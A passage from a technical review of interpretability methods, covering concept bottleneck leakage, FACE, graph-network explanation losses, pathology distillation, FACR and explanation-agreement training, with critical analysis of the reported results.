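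A better arrangement uses the score *c*₁ + *c*₂ − 0.5, which is right for every group except "both", and one side-channel neuron to correct that group. The two modes then agree on 75% of patients. This is the highest SIS possible with perfect accuracy, because the bottleneck mode must be wrong about at least one group. Raising SIS to 100% would reduce accuracy to 75% at best.

Two models' accuracies can differ by no more than the share of inputs on which their predictions disagree, so a side channel can add at most five percentage points of accuracy at an SIS of 95%.

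The same obstacle is much worse on MNIST-Addition, where the model has a separate output for each possible sum. To recognise a sum of 9, it must accept 0 + 9 and 9 + 0 but reject 0 + 0 and 9 + 9, which leads to the same contradiction. An equivalent set of four pairs exists for every sum from 1 to 17. Because the bottleneck mode is so inaccurate, the model can reach high overall accuracy only if its modes disagree on most inputs.

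A more capable but still readable predictor removed the conflict. One tested model, Concept Memory Reasoner, has a list of logical rules, and its side channel selects which rule to apply. In bottleneck mode it applies all of them and predicts "yes" if any rule does. Such rules can represent the sums, but the model did not learn suitable ones. When Debot and Marra gave it rules from decision trees fitted to the true digits and sums, it achieved near-perfect accuracy and SIS.

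Readable rules don't guarantee that the concepts affect the answer, though. Suppose all five concepts are true and a side channel chooses the rule "answer yes if all five are true". The rule looks like an explanation, but the side channel could have chosen "always answer yes" and produced the same answer. Similarly, Jethani and colleagues found that a model that selects parts of an input can encode the answer in its selection.

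### When a bypass may be acceptable

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that designers should not always remove such extra information, because a model with incomplete concepts may be too inaccurate to use without it. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this leakage benign if the model is accurate and still responds properly when a user corrects its concepts, and proposes training the model to predict well when all its concepts have their true values.

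Whether this is enough depends on the user. A radiologist who wants to correct an overlooked bone spur needs a model that responds to the correction, but an auditor checking whether the diagnosis also depends on the type of scanner needs to know what else the model uses. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrections while its side channel still carries a lot of information about the task.

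Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that even models without leakage can't fully explain their predictions when the concepts are incomplete. This claim seems too strong for a model with yes-or-no concepts and a readable label predictor, because its prediction follows entirely from the concepts it has, even if missing concepts make that prediction wrong.

### Extracting concepts from a frozen classifier

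Concept bottleneck models need concept labels and training from scratch. FACE instead looks for concepts inside a finished image classifier. Bhusal and colleagues divide images of one class into patches and record the activations that each patch produces in the network's last layer before classification. They approximate this table of activations, A, by the product UWᵀ, in which W holds 25 patterns of activation, the concepts, and U records how strongly each concept appears in each patch. No entry can be negative, so each patch is a sum of concepts. If *h* is the network's classification step, FACE minimises:

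½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(*h*(A) ‖ *h*(UWᵀ))

The left-hand term makes the concepts reproduce the activations, and the penalty makes them reproduce the predictions. Even a small error in the activations can change the prediction if the classification step gives it a large weight. This problem occurs with CRAFT, an earlier method that has no such penalty. The network had classified all the test images of trains correctly, but its accuracy fell to 40% on CRAFT's reconstructions, while it stayed at 100% on FACE's.

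Because the network is frozen, any loss of accuracy that Bhusal and colleagues report is on the reconstructed activations.

#### The sweep over λ

Bhusal and colleagues varied the weight λ from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10¹⁵. They judged the explanations by how quickly accuracy fell when they deleted the most important concepts and how quickly it recovered when they added those concepts to a blank representation. On ImageNet, a weight of about 10⁻⁵ improved both scores without reducing accuracy. Above about 10³, both scores and accuracy fell sharply. Some classes, such as parachutes, hardly changed even at extreme weights. On CelebA, with only four classes, explanations kept improving up to about 10⁵.

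However, a separate table for 10,000 ImageNet images casts doubt on this account:

| λ | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.302 |
| 0.1 | 0.420 |
| 1 | 0.476 |
| 10 | 0.466 |
| 10⁵ | 1.744 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1.866 |

If training always found the true minimum of the loss, a larger weight on the KL divergence could never increase the divergence. The divergence rose, so training must have failed to minimise the loss. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that matching predictions across 1,000 classes is difficult. Whatever the reason, the damage at high weights doesn't measure how much accuracy would be lost through closer agreement.

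The results at low weights are also puzzling, because the divergence is the same at 10⁻²⁵, which is effectively no penalty, as at 10⁻⁵. In the paper's main comparison on ImageNet, CRAFT has a divergence of 0.240 and FACE has 0.220, which is lower than any value in the sweep. At 0.302, FACE would have done worse than CRAFT.

Part of FACE's advantage may come from its structured starting values. For images of golf balls, replacing them with random ones raised the divergence from 0.09 to 1.49 and cut the deletion score from 0.92 to 0.39, even though the penalty was present in both cases. To isolate the penalty's effect, the main comparison would need to include a version of FACE with the same starting values and λ = 0.

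The deletion scores also need careful interpretation. FACE scored 0.891 on ImageNet and CRAFT scored 0.752, but FACE concentrates importance in very few concepts. With 25 concepts, its sparsity measure would be 0.96 if one concept had all the importance and 0.92 if two shared it equally. FACE's sparsity was 0.947 on COCO, another set of photographs. Each analysis uses images from a single class, so one concept that amounts to "this is a train" could match the predictions and do very well on the deletion test. Similarly, FLINT's attributes sometimes became copies of class scores. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people understand FACE's concepts better.

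### Learning concepts and a tree together

*SurroCBM* also leaves the black box unchanged, but trains a new encoder to find concepts and a small decision tree to predict from them. A fidelity loss brings the tree's output closer to the black box's. The method then generates new images by varying the concepts, labels them with the black box's outputs, and continues training on them, so no human labels are needed.

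Each test image showed three handwritten digits. On the hardest task, summing the digits, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 73.2% with the generated images. The tree used three concepts and 27 nodes. Accuracy on easier tasks started at 88% to 94% and improved by one to six points. The results show that more training inputs help, but they include no comparison without the fidelity loss.

### Limiting what the concepts carry

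Galliamov and colleagues propose a regulariser that targets leakage within the concepts. It penalises the mutual information between the image and the concepts, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. Separate terms reward accurate concepts and labels. The aim is for the concepts to keep the information the task needs and drop the rest. The method is related to faithfulness regularisers but isn't strictly one, because it has no side channel and doesn't penalise disagreement.

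The table shows accuracy for the basic model that passes on probabilities and learns its concepts and labels together. The last column gives results for two versions of the regulariser.

| Data set | Black box | Without the regulariser | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 91.9% | 70.8% | 72.7%, 72.6% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 89.3% | 87.6% | 87.8%, 87.4% |
| aPY (everyday objects and animals) | 86.6% | 79.7% | 85.0%, 86.0% |

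The concepts also became more reliable. On CUB, a measure of leakage within individual concepts fell from 4.69 to about 2.0. As the researchers gradually replaced groups of predicted concepts with their true values, accuracy averaged about 65%, compared with 54% for the unregularised model.

Galliamov and colleagues say that their regularised models consistently outperform the originals. Accuracy did improve consistently on CUB, but on AwA2 it fell in seven of the 14 comparisons across different kinds of concept model.

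It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. Adding it required a new layer that puts random noise into the concepts, and the paper doesn't report results for a model with this layer but a penalty weight of zero. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.9 changed accuracy on CUB by less than one percentage point. In some cases, the regularised models' concepts contained more information about the image than those of the unregularised models, although the penalty is supposed to reduce this information.

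## What do these regularisers achieve in graph-based models?

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Graphs play three roles in research on faithfulness. In a self-explainable graph network, the graph is the input and the explanation is a small part of it, such as the bonds that make a molecule toxic. A pathology system from 2026 builds a graph of neighbouring cells from an ordinary image, and a student model imitates an opaque teacher partly through this graph. A facial-expression recognition system uses a causal graph, a set of statements such as "lowering the brow contributes to a look of pain", and trains the model to be consistent with them. The extra losses in these systems compare different things, so good results for one are weak evidence for the others.

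### How a graph network selects its explanation

A graph neural network describes each atom by a list of numbers and repeatedly updates the list using those of the neighbouring atoms, a process called message passing. A self-explainable graph network also has an explainer, which takes the lists for two joined atoms and gives their bond a score between 0 and 1. The network then processes the molecule again with every bond weakened according to its score, and a classifier predicts from the result. The high-scoring bonds form the explanation. (Lee and colleagues' toxicity network also took molecules as input, but separate decision trees described it.)

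The classifier predicts from the explanation, as in a concept bottleneck, so there is no second model whose answer could differ. Even so, the selected bonds may not be the reason for the prediction, because the explainer has access to the whole molecule and a bond with a score of 0.3 still passes some information to the classifier. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports that such explanations can be unrelated to how the networks infer labels.

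*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu et al., 2026) compares four designs that differ mainly in their losses. GAT has only the task loss. SMGNN adds a size penalty, the average edge score, which pushes the score of any bond the classifier doesn't need towards 0. GSAT adds the KL divergence between the scores and a fixed value. If that value is 0.5, an unneeded bond's score settles near 0.5, so the bond keeps about half its influence. CAL trains the unselected part of the graph to be uninformative and the prediction to stay correct when material from another graph replaces that part.

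The size penalty can reduce accuracy. On artificial graphs, SMGNN's accuracy was about 95% to 97% at low penalty weights, 93% at a weight of 0.5 and 81% at a weight of 1. At the highest weights, even the scores of the important edges became unstable.

### What the usual losses reward

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) proves that penalties like SMGNN's and GSAT's favour "trivial explanations", the smallest subgraphs that still give the same label. The proof assumes that the network classifies every graph correctly and treats each edge as either in or out of the explanation. The task loss is then as low as it can be, so the total loss is lowest when the explanation is one of these subgraphs.

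Two different rules can have the same trivial explanation. For example, one rule might answer "yes" if a graph has at least one edge, and another if every node has an edge. Both answer "yes" for a triangle, and still do when the triangle is reduced to a single edge and its two endpoints. A person who sees that edge as the explanation can't tell which rule the network uses.

A stricter kind of explanation, called a prime implicant, must guarantee the answer whatever other parts of the graph someone adds back. One edge is still enough under the first rule, but the second rule needs two, because adding back the third node without its edges would change the answer to "no". Prime implicants therefore distinguish the two rules, but finding them requires checking the network on a huge number of subgraphs.

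Faithfulness scores for graphs usually combine two tests. An explanation is sufficient if changing the rest of the graph leaves the answer the same, and necessary if changing the explanation alters the answer. Azzolin and colleagues define sufficiency as e^(−*q*) and necessity as 1 − e^(−*p*), where *q* and *p* are the shares of changes that alter the answer in each test. They then take the harmonic mean, which is zero if either score is zero. (By this formula, necessity can't exceed 0.63, although the paper gives its maximum as 1.)

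Under the first rule, a single edge of the triangle has zero necessity, and therefore zero faithfulness, because the other two edges still produce a "yes". This seems harsh, since each of the three edges is enough for the answer on its own. Only the whole triangle gets the best score. A molecule with two toxic groups would raise the same difficulty. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, had already found limitations in both the networks and the measures of faithfulness.

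The usual losses do better when the label depends on whether the graph contains a certain pattern, such as a ring of atoms. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for such labels, the trivial explanation of a graph that contains the pattern is also a prime implicant. Their proof doesn't cover CAL, whose loss does more than favour small explanations.

### Matching hidden representations

*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2023) studies the same ambiguity in tools that explain an already trained network. One such tool, GNNExplainer, searches for a small subgraph that preserves the prediction. Zhao and colleagues ran it twice on a film review whose words formed the nodes of a graph. The review, labelled positive, said that the film wouldn't win any academy awards but would win some hearts. One run gave the explanation "definitely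 win some hearts". The other gave "win academy awards", which sounds positive only because the tool left out the negation.

Zhao and colleagues added an alignment loss to the search for an explanatory subgraph, penalising the distance between the network's hidden representations of the whole graph and the candidate subgraph. Two subgraphs that lead to the same label for different reasons may have quite different representations, so this loss can distinguish explanations that the label alone can't. They tried ordinary distance, distances to a set of reference points, a mixture of Gaussian distributions and a learned estimate of mutual information.

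They report more faithful and consistent explanations on artificial and real data. Because the network stays frozen, its accuracy can't change. However, matching hidden representations still compares outputs of the network's early layers, which may be misleading for a subgraph unlike any graph in the training data.

### Training a network to repeat its explanation

In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) add a loss to the self-explainable network itself. If the selected subgraph contains what drives the prediction, a network that receives only that subgraph should select the same edges again. They found that existing networks often select different ones. In data with human-annotated explanations, the important edges mostly kept their scores, while the scores of some unimportant edges changed.

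The later paper by Tai and colleagues traces this to message passing. An edge's score depends on its surroundings, and weakening the unselected edges changes those surroundings. Some edges seem to get high, stable scores because of features of their own nodes, while others get high scores mainly because of their neighbours.

The remedy, self-consistency fine-tuning, starts from a network trained in the usual way and freezes its encoder, which computes a list of numbers for each node. It then feeds each explanation back into the network and fine-tunes the explainer and classifier, penalising the absolute difference between the first and second sets of edge scores. A bond that scores 0.7 in the first pass and 0.4 in the second adds 0.3 to the penalty.

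On their project page, Tai and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation leads to self-consistency. The method relies on the converse, that self-consistency leads to faithfulness, and this holds if faithfulness means that the explanation reproduces the prediction. When the loss is zero, both passes give every edge the same score. If the network applies both sets of scores to the original graph, the classifier receives the same input twice and must give the same answer.

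But this is fidelity between two outputs, and an uninformative explainer can achieve it. An explainer that always gives every edge a score of 0.5 is perfectly self-consistent. So is one that selects the same single edge of the triangle both times, even though that edge's necessity is zero under the first rule.

#### Explanation scores and accuracy

The method's four benchmarks are artificial graphs containing one of two patterns (BA-2Motifs), molecules with or without a three-membered ring (3MR), molecules with or without a benzene ring (Benzene), and molecules that may cause genetic mutations (Mutagenicity). The results below are second-hand, from Paper Notes' online summary, *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*. Lower variation means more consistent explanations. The AUC is a percentage and counts edges in the human-annotated explanation as positives.

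| Network and data | Variation between explanations: before → after | AUC against annotations: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, BA-2Motifs | 10.44 → 3.48 | 99.3 → 99.9 |
| SMGNN, Benzene | 16.06 → 7.19 | 84.4 → 90.1 |
| GSAT, BA-2Motifs | 4.58 → 2.73 | 98.4 → 99.3 |
| GSAT, Benzene | 6.93 → 2.32 | 90.7 → 92.8 |

On Mutagenicity, predictions changed less when the network received only its explanation, with the measured change falling from 1.72 to 0.61 for SMGNN and from 1.11 to 0.17 for GSAT. Some improvement was likely because the loss trains for this almost directly. The higher AUC is more informative because the loss doesn't use the annotations. One of the AUC gains is doubtful, though, because the later paper by Tai and colleagues lists 99.3 for the ordinary GSAT on BA-2Motifs, the same as the fine-tuned score in the summary.

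The AUC measures plausibility, because the annotations show what determines the correct label, while a network may use something else. For tasks like the ring benchmarks, Azzolin and colleagues prove that a size penalty already has a suitable target. A task such as "does every node have an edge?" would be a harder test.

GAT, which has no penalty on the size of its explanations, shows most clearly how self-consistency training can fail. According to Paper Notes, this training reduced the variation in GAT's explanations on Mutagenicity to almost nothing (0.04), but its AUC was only 81.8. The later paper reports an AUC of 91.7 for the ordinary GAT. The scores of important and unimportant edges had converged, so the explanations were very consistent but much less useful. Self-consistency training therefore needs a second penalty that favours small explanations, but the scores also converge if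 that penalty is too strong.

The summary lists classification accuracy among the measures that improved but gives no figures. Freezing the encoder and keeping the task loss should limit any drop in accuracy, but the classifier still has to adapt to different edge scores.

#### Correcting the scores without retraining the explainer

Tai and colleagues later tested whether the benefit requires a regulariser. Their method, Self-Denoising, leaves the explainer unchanged and lowers the scores of unstable edges. If an edge scores *m* in the first pass and its score changes by Δ in the second, its new score is *m*(1 − *η*Δ), or zero if that is negative. With *η* = 1, an edge that scores 0.9 and then 0.5 drops to 0.54, so it now ranks below an edge that scores 0.8 both times and stays at 0.8.

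The explanations' AUC against the annotations improved in all 16 combinations of network and data set, by up to 3.9 points, with 4% to 6% more computation. However, for GAT on Mutagenicity, the explanations became more plausible, with AUC rising from 91.7 to 93.1, but less able to reproduce the network's predictions. The change in predictions when the network receives only its explanation rose from 0.37 to 1.22.

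Classification accuracy changed little with the new scores alone. After the classifier was trained for ten more passes, accuracy was higher than the original network's in almost every case, including a rise from 91.5% to 92.9% for GSAT on Benzene. GSAT on BA-2Motifs was already at 100% and stayed there. But in the main comparison, the original classifier didn't get the same extra training, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better explanations and how much from further training.

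Other work supports the idea that repeated passes can identify irrelevant edges. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) describes feeding edge scores back into a network repeatedly, with or without fine-tuning. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) instead combines the explanations of several separately trained networks. With SMGNN on Benzene, this reached an AUC of 91.4, slightly better than self-consistency training, but five networks need about five times the computation.

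### A separate channel for simple rules

Some reasons for a prediction can't be expressed as a subgraph. Suppose a graph has 12 red nodes and 9 blue ones, and the task is to name the more common colour. Highlighting a few red nodes doesn't show the comparison, which a simple formula (red count minus blue count) expresses completely.

Azzolin and colleagues therefore combine a self-explainable graph network with a linear model. The linear model sums each feature over all the nodes and weights the totals, ignoring the edges. A small network then combines the outputs of these two channels. All the parts are trained together on the task, and no loss penalises disagreement between the channels, so any gain in faithfulness comes from having each channel handle the kind of reason it can express.

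To find out which channel a trained network uses, they set each channel's output to zero in turn. These are the accuracies for the version based on SMGNN, in percentages:

| Task | SMGNN alone | Both channels | Subgraph channel off | Linear channel off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which colour is more common? | 99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| Is there a cycle and at least two red nodes? | 95 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
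| Which pattern does the graph contain? | 93 | 93 | 34 | 93 |

This is good evidence because it comes from intervening on the network's internal values. On the colour task, the linear weights account for essentially all of the prediction. On the mixed task, the prediction depends on both channels, as it should. However, Azzolin and colleagues designed the first two tasks, which divide unusually neatly into node counts and patterns.

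Accuracy on five real data sets stayed close to that of the self-explainable networks alone. For SMGNN, the largest gain was from 97 to 99 on AIDS and the only loss was from 66 to 65 on BBBP, both sets of molecules. An ordinary opaque graph network scored 68 on BBBP. With spreads of two to five points, none of these differences is clear. Results varied when the test graphs were unlike the training graphs. Adding the linear channel to SMGNN raised accuracy from 55% to 93% on one version of the mixed task, but lowered it from 62% to 43% on one version of the pattern task.

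When the network relies on its subgraph channel, the explanation can still be trivial in Azzolin and colleagues' sense. The linear channel helps by handling reasons that the subgraph channel would express badly.

### A cell graph that imitates a pathology model

Pathology foundation models are large networks that convert small square images of tissue, called tiles, into lists of numbers called embeddings, which other models use for diagnosis. *Cellular-Communication-Level Interpretability for Pathology Foundation Models via Graph Distillation on Microenvironment* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces G-Interp, a system that treats a foundation model as a frozen black box and trains a smaller student to produce the same embeddings.

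One branch of the student builds a graph of the cells in a tile. Software finds each cell's nucleus, and the system describes it with 51 numbers covering its shape, cell type and position, then joins each cell to its five nearest neighbours. A graph neural network computes an embedding from this graph and gives attention scores to the cells and, in most versions, to the connections between them. The second branch is ResNet-18, an ordinary but opaque image classifier that processes the tile directly. The student combines both branches' outputs.

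The distillation loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the student's and teacher's embeddings, so it is zero when the two point in the same direction. Unlike most faithfulness regularisers, it compares internal representations instead of predictions. A tile therefore gets the same cell scores whether the later task is to predict a protein's status or to classify a tumour, although the two tasks may depend on different cells.

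#### Diagnostic accuracy

Xiao and colleagues trained the student on tiles from 1,133 breast-cancer slides. To test it, they froze it and trained a separate model to classify whole slides from its embeddings. The table shows the average AUC over five cross-validation folds for two combinations of teacher and data set.

| Model | Cancer in lymph nodes, UNI v2 as teacher | Seven tissue classes, Phikon v2 as teacher |
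|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.956 | 0.783 |
| Image branch without a teacher | 0.803 | 0.702 |
| Image branch with the teacher | 0.857 | 0.783 |
| Best version with both branches | 0.956 | 0.794 |

Adding the cell graph greatly improved the student on the lymph-node slides, and the best version matched a teacher with more than 20 times as many parameters. But that version had the best test result of nine with both branches, so its result is probably too favourable. The lymph-node set also has only 130 slides, or 26 per fold. No student in the comparison used only the graph branch, so it is unclear how much of the teacher a readable cell graph can reproduce by itself.

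This matters because the student can rely on the opaque branch. In one version, a gate sets how much each branch contributes for each tile, and its values varied widely. Example tiles suggest that the student relied more on the graph in areas dense with cells and more on the image elsewhere. In another version, each cell's representation can draw directly on the image branch, so the cell scores may also reflect information that isn't in the graph.

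#### The occlusion test

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the cells with the highest attention scores affect the teacher's embedding of a tile. They covered those cells, fed the altered tile to the teacher and measured how much the embedding changed, then did the same with the lowest-scoring cells and with random cells. For all three teachers, covering the highest-scoring cells changed the embedding most.

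This is stronger evidence than the distillation loss because it intervenes on the black box's own input. It would be stronger still if the test matched the area covered as well as the percentage of cells. Tumour cells often have large nuclei, and covering a larger area would probably change the embedding more, whichever cells it contained. Xiao and colleagues also interpret highly scored connections as evidence of communication between cells, but covering a cell can't show whether the black box uses that cell's relationship with a neighbour.

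### A model that must obey a causal graph

*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents FACR, a system that uses a graph to specify which facial movements should affect a prediction. These movements are action units, a standard set that includes brow lowering and nose wrinkling. One network estimates a score between 0 and 1 for each unit in a photograph, and a small classifier predicts pain or an emotion from these scores alone, as in a concept bottleneck.

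The graph lists the units that should raise or lower the score for each class. Training adds two losses, both based on setting one unit's score to zero and recalculating the prediction. If the graph marks the unit as a cause, the sensitivity loss requires the class's logit to change by at least a set margin in the right direction. If the graph marks the unit as irrelevant, the invariance loss penalises the square of any change.

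For example, suppose the margin is 1 and the logit for pain is 2.0. If removing brow lowering reduces the logit to 1.7, the change is 0.3 and the sensitivity loss is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If removing an irrelevant smile reduces it to 1.8, the invariance loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The total loss also includes the ordinary task loss and a term that trains the unit scores on labelled movements.

As printed, the sensitivity loss applies even when the movement is absent. If the brow is not lowered, for example, a correct score is close to zero, so setting it to zero hardly changes the prediction. The model can then reduce the loss only by overestimating the score or making the classifier extremely sensitive to small values.

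#### Pain in people the model hasn't seen

The pain data contain 48,398 video frames of 25 people, with pain present in 17.3% of frames. The labels come from a formula called PSPI:

PSPI = brow lowering + max(cheek raising, eyelid tightening) + max(nose wrinkling, upper-lip raising) + eye closure

A frame counts as pain if the total is above zero. The graph marks these six units as the causes of pain. Huynh and colleagues trained the model on 24 of the 25 people and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each person with three random starts. One person had no pain frames, so the AUC and the agreement with the formula are averaged over the other 24. Agreement measures the overlap between the units the model invokes and the six in the formula. Sensitivity and invariance are each the share of interventions that gave the required result.

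| Training | Agreement with formula | Sensitivity | Invariance | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the two losses | 0.081 | 0.431 | 0.607 | 0.828 |
| Invariance weight 2 | 0.660 | 0.658 | 0.318 | 0.789 |
| Invariance weight 4 | 0.639 | 0.642 | 0.489 | 0.791 |
| Invariance weight 8 | 0.569 | 0.589 | 0.911 | 0.794 |

Huynh and colleagues chose a weight of 8. Agreement with the formula rose from 0.08 to 0.57, while the AUC fell from 0.828 to 0.794 (p = 0.021). They had no separate validation group, so they chose the weight after seeing results for the test group. This hardly affects the estimated fall in AUC, since the AUC was similar at all three weights.

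The loss in accuracy comes from imperfect recognition of the six units, not from information missing from the graph. The formula defines the labels, so a model that recognised all six units perfectly could follow the graph and make no mistakes. An unconstrained model that misses a lowered brow can compensate with other movements that tend to accompany pain, but FACR penalises this. The AUC of 0.828 therefore depended partly on cues that the graph rules out.

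The higher agreement is also what the losses train for, since the same six units appear in the training graph and in the test. Testing on new people shows that the model's adherence to the graph generalises, but as Huynh and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the model identified the causes of pain.

#### When the graph is wrong

A second experiment covered seven classes, six emotions and a neutral expression, with training and test images from different data sets. Huynh and colleagues learned the graph from action-unit labels produced by an AI model, GPT-4V, and compared it with a shuffled graph and a verified graph based on EMFACS, an established list of the facial movements typical of each emotion. They measured how well the model recognised the emotions, averaged across classes (macro-F1), and how many of the action units it invoked were active in the image.

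| Training | Agreement with graph | Invoked units truly active | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the two losses | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Learned graph | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Shuffled graph | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Verified graph | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

With the learned graph, the two losses made the model follow the graph much more closely, but the units it invoked were no more likely to be active. The share of invoked units that were active rose only with the verified graph, to 0.59. Most of that rise probably comes from the graph itself, because the paper reports 0.50 for the verified graph without the losses. The losses would then have added only 0.09.

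The model trained on the shuffled graph had an agreement of 0.71 with that graph, compared with 0.44 for the unshuffled one. It also had the highest macro-F1. With only three runs per setting, this small lead may be due to chance, but the result shows that a wrong graph can't be detected from recognition scores.

FACR therefore penalises the network for departing from the supplied graph, even if the graph is wrong. A faithfulness regulariser in the usual sense would instead penalise a graph that misdescribed the network. A hospital could use FACR to build a new pain detector that relies mainly on movements that clinicians have approved, but not to find out how an existing detector works.

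#### Explaining the prediction in words

Huynh and colleagues also added a small language model that writes a sentence naming the active units. When they trained it only to name these units, setting a unit's score to zero removed that unit from the sentence just 6% of the time. The sentences reflected which units usually occur together rather than the scores behind the prediction.

They then made the language model much less likely to name any unit with a score below 0.5, which raised the share to 62%. The remaining failures don't necessarily mean that the sentence ignores the scores, because a unit can't disappear from a sentence that never mentioned it. As a comparison, they gave a frozen language model a written list of active units and removed one. The model, which had no training for faithfulness, changed its answer as the graph implied 57% of the time. These results don't show which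 system is more faithful, because the first test measures changes in the wording of an explanation and the second measures changes in the answer.

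## How have similar losses performed for language models and feature attributions?

Like FACR, several methods train for consistency without a surrogate *g*. Some make different explanation tools agree about one network, while others make a language model's answer consistent with the words or reasoning steps it gives in support.

### Training a network so that explanation tools agree

A feature attribution scores each input feature by its influence on a prediction. LIME and SHAP both produce such scores, but they often rank the features differently, which leaves users little basis for choosing between them. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues trained the network so that the tools agree more often.

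Their loss uses two gradient-based tools. Grad measures how fast the output changes with each feature at the input itself. IntGrad averages that rate along a straight line from a reference input to the real one. Suppose a network computes *x*₁² + 3*x*₂, the first feature is 2 and the reference input is all zeros. Grad scores the features 4 and 3, ranking the first higher, while IntGrad scores them 2 and 3, ranking the second higher. Both results are correct, but they differ because the network's output curves, so its rate of change at the input is not the same as its average rate along the line.

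The training objective is:

total loss = (1 − λ) × task loss − λ × [μ × rank correlation + (1 − μ) × score correlation]

The correlations compare the two tools' scores, and μ sets the weight given to their ranking. The paper has a plus sign before λ, but minimising the loss as printed would reward disagreement between the tools.

On California housing data, the researchers measured how often two tools ranked a pair of features in the same order. Agreement between Grad and IntGrad rose from 87% to 96% on test data. Agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad, another gradient tool, rose from 56% to 79%, although neither was used in training.

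The table shows test accuracy in percentages, with μ = 0.75 for the regularised networks.

| Data set | Linear model | Network, λ = 0 | Network, λ = 0.5 | Network, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| California housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider the drop in accuracy acceptable as long as the network still beats a linear model. At λ = 0.5, the bank network kept almost all of its advantage over the linear model, but the housing network lost about half. When they used only the score correlation (μ = 0), accuracy on the housing data at λ = 0.5 fell to 80.3%, below the linear model's.

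Accuracy probably falls because the penalty makes the network more linear. If the gradient at each input equals the average gradient along the path to it, the output cannot curve much. The researchers fitted linear models to the network's output on random planes through the data, and the fit improved as λ rose. However, this kind of linearity is not enough to make the tools agree, since weight decay, an ordinary penalty on large parameters, also made the network more linear but hardly improved agreement.

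#### Did the explanations become uninformative?

Explanation tools could also agree because their scores had become meaningless. To test for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random noise features, then counted how often each tool ranked at least one of them in its top five. A random ranking would do so more than 98% of the time.

On the electricity data, LIME did so for 11.8% of predictions without the penalty and 9.1% with it. SmoothGrad's rate on the bank data fell from 43.1% to 0.1%. Across six tools and three data sets, the rate fell in 12 cases, rose in five and stayed at zero in one.

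The researchers conclude that the penalty doesn't corrupt the explanations. But all five increases were on the housing data, where accuracy also fell most, and SHAP's rate there rose from 8.7% to 20.4%. Rejecting pure noise is also a fairly easy test, because tools could pass it while agreeing on the wrong order for the seven real housing features.

#### Penalising the wrong reasons

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) penalises explanations for a different purpose. Like FACR's invariance loss, its penalty changes which features *f* uses. A person marks features that shouldn't matter, and the loss includes the squared gradient of the output with respect to those features.

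In one test, handwritten digits had a grey patch in a corner. Its shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images, and the researchers report that their penalty overcame the problem. On small artificial images, two rules both gave the right answer, and networks always learned the same one. Marking that rule's pixels in as few as 50 examples made the network use the other rule. The method can correct a known fault, but it can't be used to explain a network that must stay unchanged.

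### Text classifiers that select their own evidence

In a select-then-predict model, a selector reads a whole text and picks out some words, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. The selected words should therefore be a faithful explanation, but Jethani and colleagues found that the selector can encode the label in its choice of words.

In a master's thesis at TU Delft, *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, Holvoet (2025) attributes this to joint training, which lets the two parts develop a code for the label that doesn't depend on the meaning of the selected text. For example, the selector might pick a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one.

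Holvoet measures unfaithfulness with an independent predictor, such as a classifier trained on full texts, which has never had the chance to learn the code:

unfaithfulness = accuracy of the jointly trained predictor − accuracy of the independent predictor

Both predictors read the same selected words. If the jointly trained predictor classifies 90% of reviews correctly and the independent one 55%, the score is the difference, 35 percentage points. Holvoet adds an unfaithfulness loss that trains the model to reduce this gap, and reports that the selected words became more faithful and more plausible.

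The gap can overstate or understate unfaithfulness. A classifier trained on full reviews may do badly on isolated phrases because it was never trained on such short inputs. A selector might classify a review as positive because it names a popular director, then select the word "wonderful". Both predictors would output "positive", so the gap would be zero even though "wonderful" was not the reason for the selector's classification.

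G-RAT, a method by Hu and Yu that Holvoet describes, is closer to a faithfulness regulariser in the usual sense. A guidance model makes a prediction from the whole text, and the loss penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between that prediction and the one based on the selected words. This penalty alone wouldn't stop the selector from using a code to pass on the label. For example, if selecting a full stop signals "positive", the prediction based on it can still match the full-text prediction perfectly. G-RAT therefore also trains the selector to choose words that the guidance model scores as important. According to Holvoet, experiments with G-RAT showed that it was robust to this kind of failure.

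#### Explaining a prediction by example

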